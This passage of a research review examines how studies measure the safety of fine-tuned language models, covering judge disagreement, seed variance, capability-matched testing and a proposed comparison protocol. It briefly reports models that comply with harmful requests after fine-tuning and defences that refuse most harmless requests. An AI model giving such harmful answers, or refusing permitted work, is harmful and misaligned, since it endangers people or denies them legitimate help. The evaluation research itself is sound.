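Scores from separate papers can't settle that comparison. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama2-7B in Wu and colleagues' experiments gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of harmful requests. Li, Si and colleagues measured 0.0% for Llama-2-chat-7B in *SaLoRA* (2025), and Qi and colleagues measured 0.3% in 2023. That gap of over 30 percentage points is larger than the effect of any defence Wu and colleagues tested on the model.

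### Why the starting scores differ

| Study | Model, as named | Requests | Judge | Before | After ordinary training on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 500 AdvBench, 500 BeaverTails | BeaverTails moderation model | 30.9% | 33.1% |
| Li, Si and colleagues | Llama-2-chat-7B | 30% of AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 23.7% to 31.7% |
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 330 from HEx-PHI | GPT-4, top rating only | 0.3% | 16.1% |

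The choice of requests probably explains part of the gap. If Wu and colleagues' model refused everything from AdvBench, all 309 of its unsafe answers came from BeaverTails, a rate of 62%. Du and colleagues tested the original Llama 3 on six sets of requests and scored the answers with the same keyword rule. Its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% to 18%, and Qwen 2's ranged from 3% to 50%. Some of the sets contain jailbreaks, but Llama 3's rate also differed between the two sets of plain requests, at 3.6% and 10.9%.

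The prompt template may also affect the scores. Wu and colleagues formatted their training data with the Alpaca template, which begins "Below is an instruction that describes a task". If they also tested the untuned model this way, it received harmful requests without the markers used in a chat model's safety training, and may have refused less often.

The most important unknown is whether Wu and colleagues used the base or the chat version of Llama 2. They never call theirs the chat version, and "Llama2-7B" is normally the name of the base model. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way and calls the chat version "Llama2-7B-Chat". But Wu and colleagues describe all their models as already aligned to some extent, and their Llama model's starting score of 30.9% is far below the 68.6% that Qi, Panda and colleagues found for the base model on HEx-PHI. Their Vicuna and Qwen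 models started within four points of Llama, which suggests that the requests, judge or template raised all three scores.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the Llama model is a base model. If it is, it had almost no safety training to lose, which would explain why SFT on Alpaca did so little damage. SAP's benefit on that model would then be almost entirely added safety.

The starting score also affects which methods look good. In Li, Si and colleagues' own tests, SaLoRA kept the harmful rate of the Alpaca-trained model to about 4%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SaLoRA's harmful rate was 29.2%, well above SAP's 22.6%. But SaLoRA is designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, and a method that did this perfectly would have scored 30.9%, worse than SaLoRA, SafeInstr, Lisa and SAP. Li, Si and colleagues' test also favoured SaLoRA, because they built its protected directions from the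 70% of AdvBench not used for testing.

### What the judges count

The simplest way to score safety is to check each response for refusal phrases from a fixed list, as Du and colleagues do. *Safety Offset Learning* also uses a phrase list, but reports a judge model's harmfulness score beside it. The second score is necessary because a phrase list can misclassify harmless responses as successful attacks and harmful ones as refusals. For example, a fajita recipe offered in place of bomb instructions counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

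The opposite mistake, counting a harmful answer as a refusal, is more dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, asked the original Llama-3.1-8B how to destroy the evidence of a murder. It said it couldn't fulfil the request, then gave tips on cleaning up without raising suspicion. A list of refusal phrases that included "I can't" would have counted this as a refusal, but Llama Guard flagged it as unsafe.

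Safety scores also depend on the judge model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, which checks for harmful content, with SORRY-Bench's own evaluator, which checks whether an answer helps with the request. On models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the SORRY-Bench evaluator generally gave higher rates, since a model can engage with a bad request and still say nothing dangerous. The two judges' results were closer on larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, they often moved in opposite directions during training, so whether the model seemed to become safer depended on the judge.

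Changing the test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

### How much changes from run to run

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety scores vary between repeats of the same experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on Alpaca and Dolly, using five random seeds for each combination. They tested the models on 440 SORRY-Bench requests after each of five passes over the data.

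Fine-tuning clearly weakened safety in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this variation came from the test itself. The same model's score changed from run to run at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that adds randomness to the choice of words, and fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. One fine-tuned Llama, asked for the meanest possible message to Asian students, scolded the user in one answer and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

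A yes-or-no verdict also does not show how bad an answer is. When asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, a fine-tuned Llama produced a vague remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral wrote a list of abusive remarks. The evaluator counted both as compliance. On a separate toxicity scale from 0 to 1, Llama's answer scored 0.04 and Mistral's scored 0.90.

The length of fine-tuning can affect a safety score as much as the random seed does. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with more passes over the training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose for a pass or two and then fell, except in Llama-3.2-1B. Two methods may therefore rank differently after one pass than after five.

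Fraser and colleagues' nine-point difference is almost as large as SAP's lead over SFT on Llama-2, and about three times SAP's lead over Lisa. It is the worst case from a much smaller model, so SAP's results may well vary less. Wu and colleagues repeated SAP with three different samples of 50 contrastive pairs and got harmful scores of 22.5%, 22.7% and 22.8% on Llama-2. These repeats are good evidence that the choice of pairs matters little, but much weaker evidence that the scores would stay stable if the rest of the training varied. There are no matching repeats for SFT or Lisa.

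Small refinements are the hardest to judge. Wu and colleagues also propose an adaptive SAP, which makes the perturbation V larger in layers where the task and harmful gradients agree more. It lowered the harmful score by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the three models. The improvement is plausible, but confirming it would require runs with several random seeds.

### Measuring safety at a useful level of skill

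Whether fine-tuning damages safety can depend on the training settings. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), Hsu and colleagues left out their Llama 3 results on Alpaca because the attack success rate rose by only about 3% at a suitable learning rate. They considered a higher learning rate unrealistic because, although it would have weakened safety more, it would also have made the model much less useful.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general rule. Researchers should choose the settings that make a model best at its task, as a developer would, and then measure safety. Otherwise they may study damage that no sensible developer would cause, or credit a defence with preserving safety when the model has only learned less.

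They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers. They tried four LoRA settings for five passes each and tested every saved model on 1,840 harmful requests. Safe LoRA was the only defence they re-examined. The table gives task accuracy followed by the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. For Safe LoRA, it shows both the most accurate saved model and the safest one.

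| Model and task | Before | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, science reasoning | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen 8B, maths | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen 8B, science reasoning | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |
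| Qwen 4B, school science quiz | 78.2% / 27.0% | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |

On maths, the safest Safe LoRA version of Llama had learned very little of the task, so reporting only its 2.5% harmfulness score would make the method look misleadingly good. The most accurate version is much better evidence for Safe LoRA, since it was nearly as good at maths as plain LoRA and less than half as harmful. On science reasoning, however, the most accurate Safe LoRA models were less accurate and more harmful than the plain LoRA models. Safe LoRA may help on some tasks, but these results don't support using it without testing.

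#### When the answers are broken

The 48.7% for Qwen 4B on the school science quiz is probably misleading. Training on single-letter answers taught the model to reply to almost anything with a single letter, including harmful requests, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the model losing its ability to write an answer.

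A damaged model can instead look safe under another judge. Wang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was 10% harmful, then added random noise to its weights. As the noise grew, the BeaverTails judge flagged fewer answers as harmful. But at the strongest noise setting, the model's accuracy on the task it had been fine-tuned for was only 0.7%. Their method, Panacea, replaces the noise with a weight change chosen to raise the loss on harmful answers, and largely avoids this drop in accuracy.

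This raises a doubt about some of SAP's results. In five of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model learns to reply with only a number or a label, much as Qwen did. They use the same judge as Wang, Huang and colleagues. They measure whether each model does its task, but not whether its answers to harmful requests make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of answers to safety requests, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text. Fluent nonsense can have low perplexity, so the check is imperfect, but it would catch the worst cases.

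### What researchers seldom measure

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so a study should also report the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares defences that act while a model writes its answer. The original Llama-2 refused 17.8% of harmless requests in its test. The SafeInfer defence raised this to 20.1%, and SafeDecoding raised it to about 80%. Wu and colleagues do not report this share for SAP. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also leave it out, although XSTest, one of their sources, contains 250 harmless requests designed to measure it.

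Most of these tests use single messages. In a longer conversation, a user can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking parts. An agent, which uses tools to carry out a task, can do harm through its actions even when nothing it writes looks dangerous. If safety training mainly protects the opening of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue, a model could do well on single requests and still fail in both settings.

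Most of the testing is also in English. In the two Canadian studies, Fraser and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only English, and both groups warn that results may differ in other languages. A defence built from English refusals could easily be less effective in other languages.

Evidence on large models is also limited. The largest model in the SAP paper has 13 billion parameters, and the open models in the Canadian studies have at most 8 billion. Some work on related methods uses larger models, including Han and Takahashi's 27-billion-parameter Qwen and Bhalla and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models, but very little of it compares one defence with another. Closed models are hard to use for this because outsiders can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of safeguards the provider adds. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service,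 it became safer than the original, probably because of such safeguards.

### A minimum test for comparing two methods

A fair comparison of SAP with another method would need at least the following:

1. Start both methods from the same named model, including whether it is the base or chat version, and use the same training data and prompt template. Fang and colleagues' method helped Mistral far more than OLMo 2, so results from different models say little about which method is better.
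2. Give each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, and compare versions that have reached the same task accuracy.
3. Train each method with the same five seeds.
4. Test every model on the same harmful and harmless requests at the same temperature. Use two judges, and have a person read a sample of the answers, especially where the judges disagree.
5. Include plain SFT and a version of SAP that replaces V at every step with a random vector of the same length.

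The random control has to meet the same standard of task accuracy, because an experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues shows that noise can lower the harmful score simply by ruining the model.

For each seed, a researcher can subtract one method's harmful score from the other's. If the five differences have an average d and a standard deviation s, the standard error of d is

SE = s / √5

and d has to be about 2.8 times this large to pass the usual 5% significance test. A nine-point range over five seeds, as in Fraser and colleagues' worst case, suggests a standard deviation of about four points for one method. If both methods varied that much independently, s would be about 5.5 and only a gap of roughly seven points would be convincing. SAP's lead of 10.5 points over SFT on Llama-2 would pass, but its 2.8 points over Lisa would not. With steadier training, five seeds could confirm a smaller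 gap.

At the speeds Wu and colleagues report for Llama2-7B, five training runs each of SFT, SafeInstr, SAP and SAP with random vectors would take about 50 minutes in total if each run made one pass over 2,000 examples. Generating and checking the answers would probably take longer.
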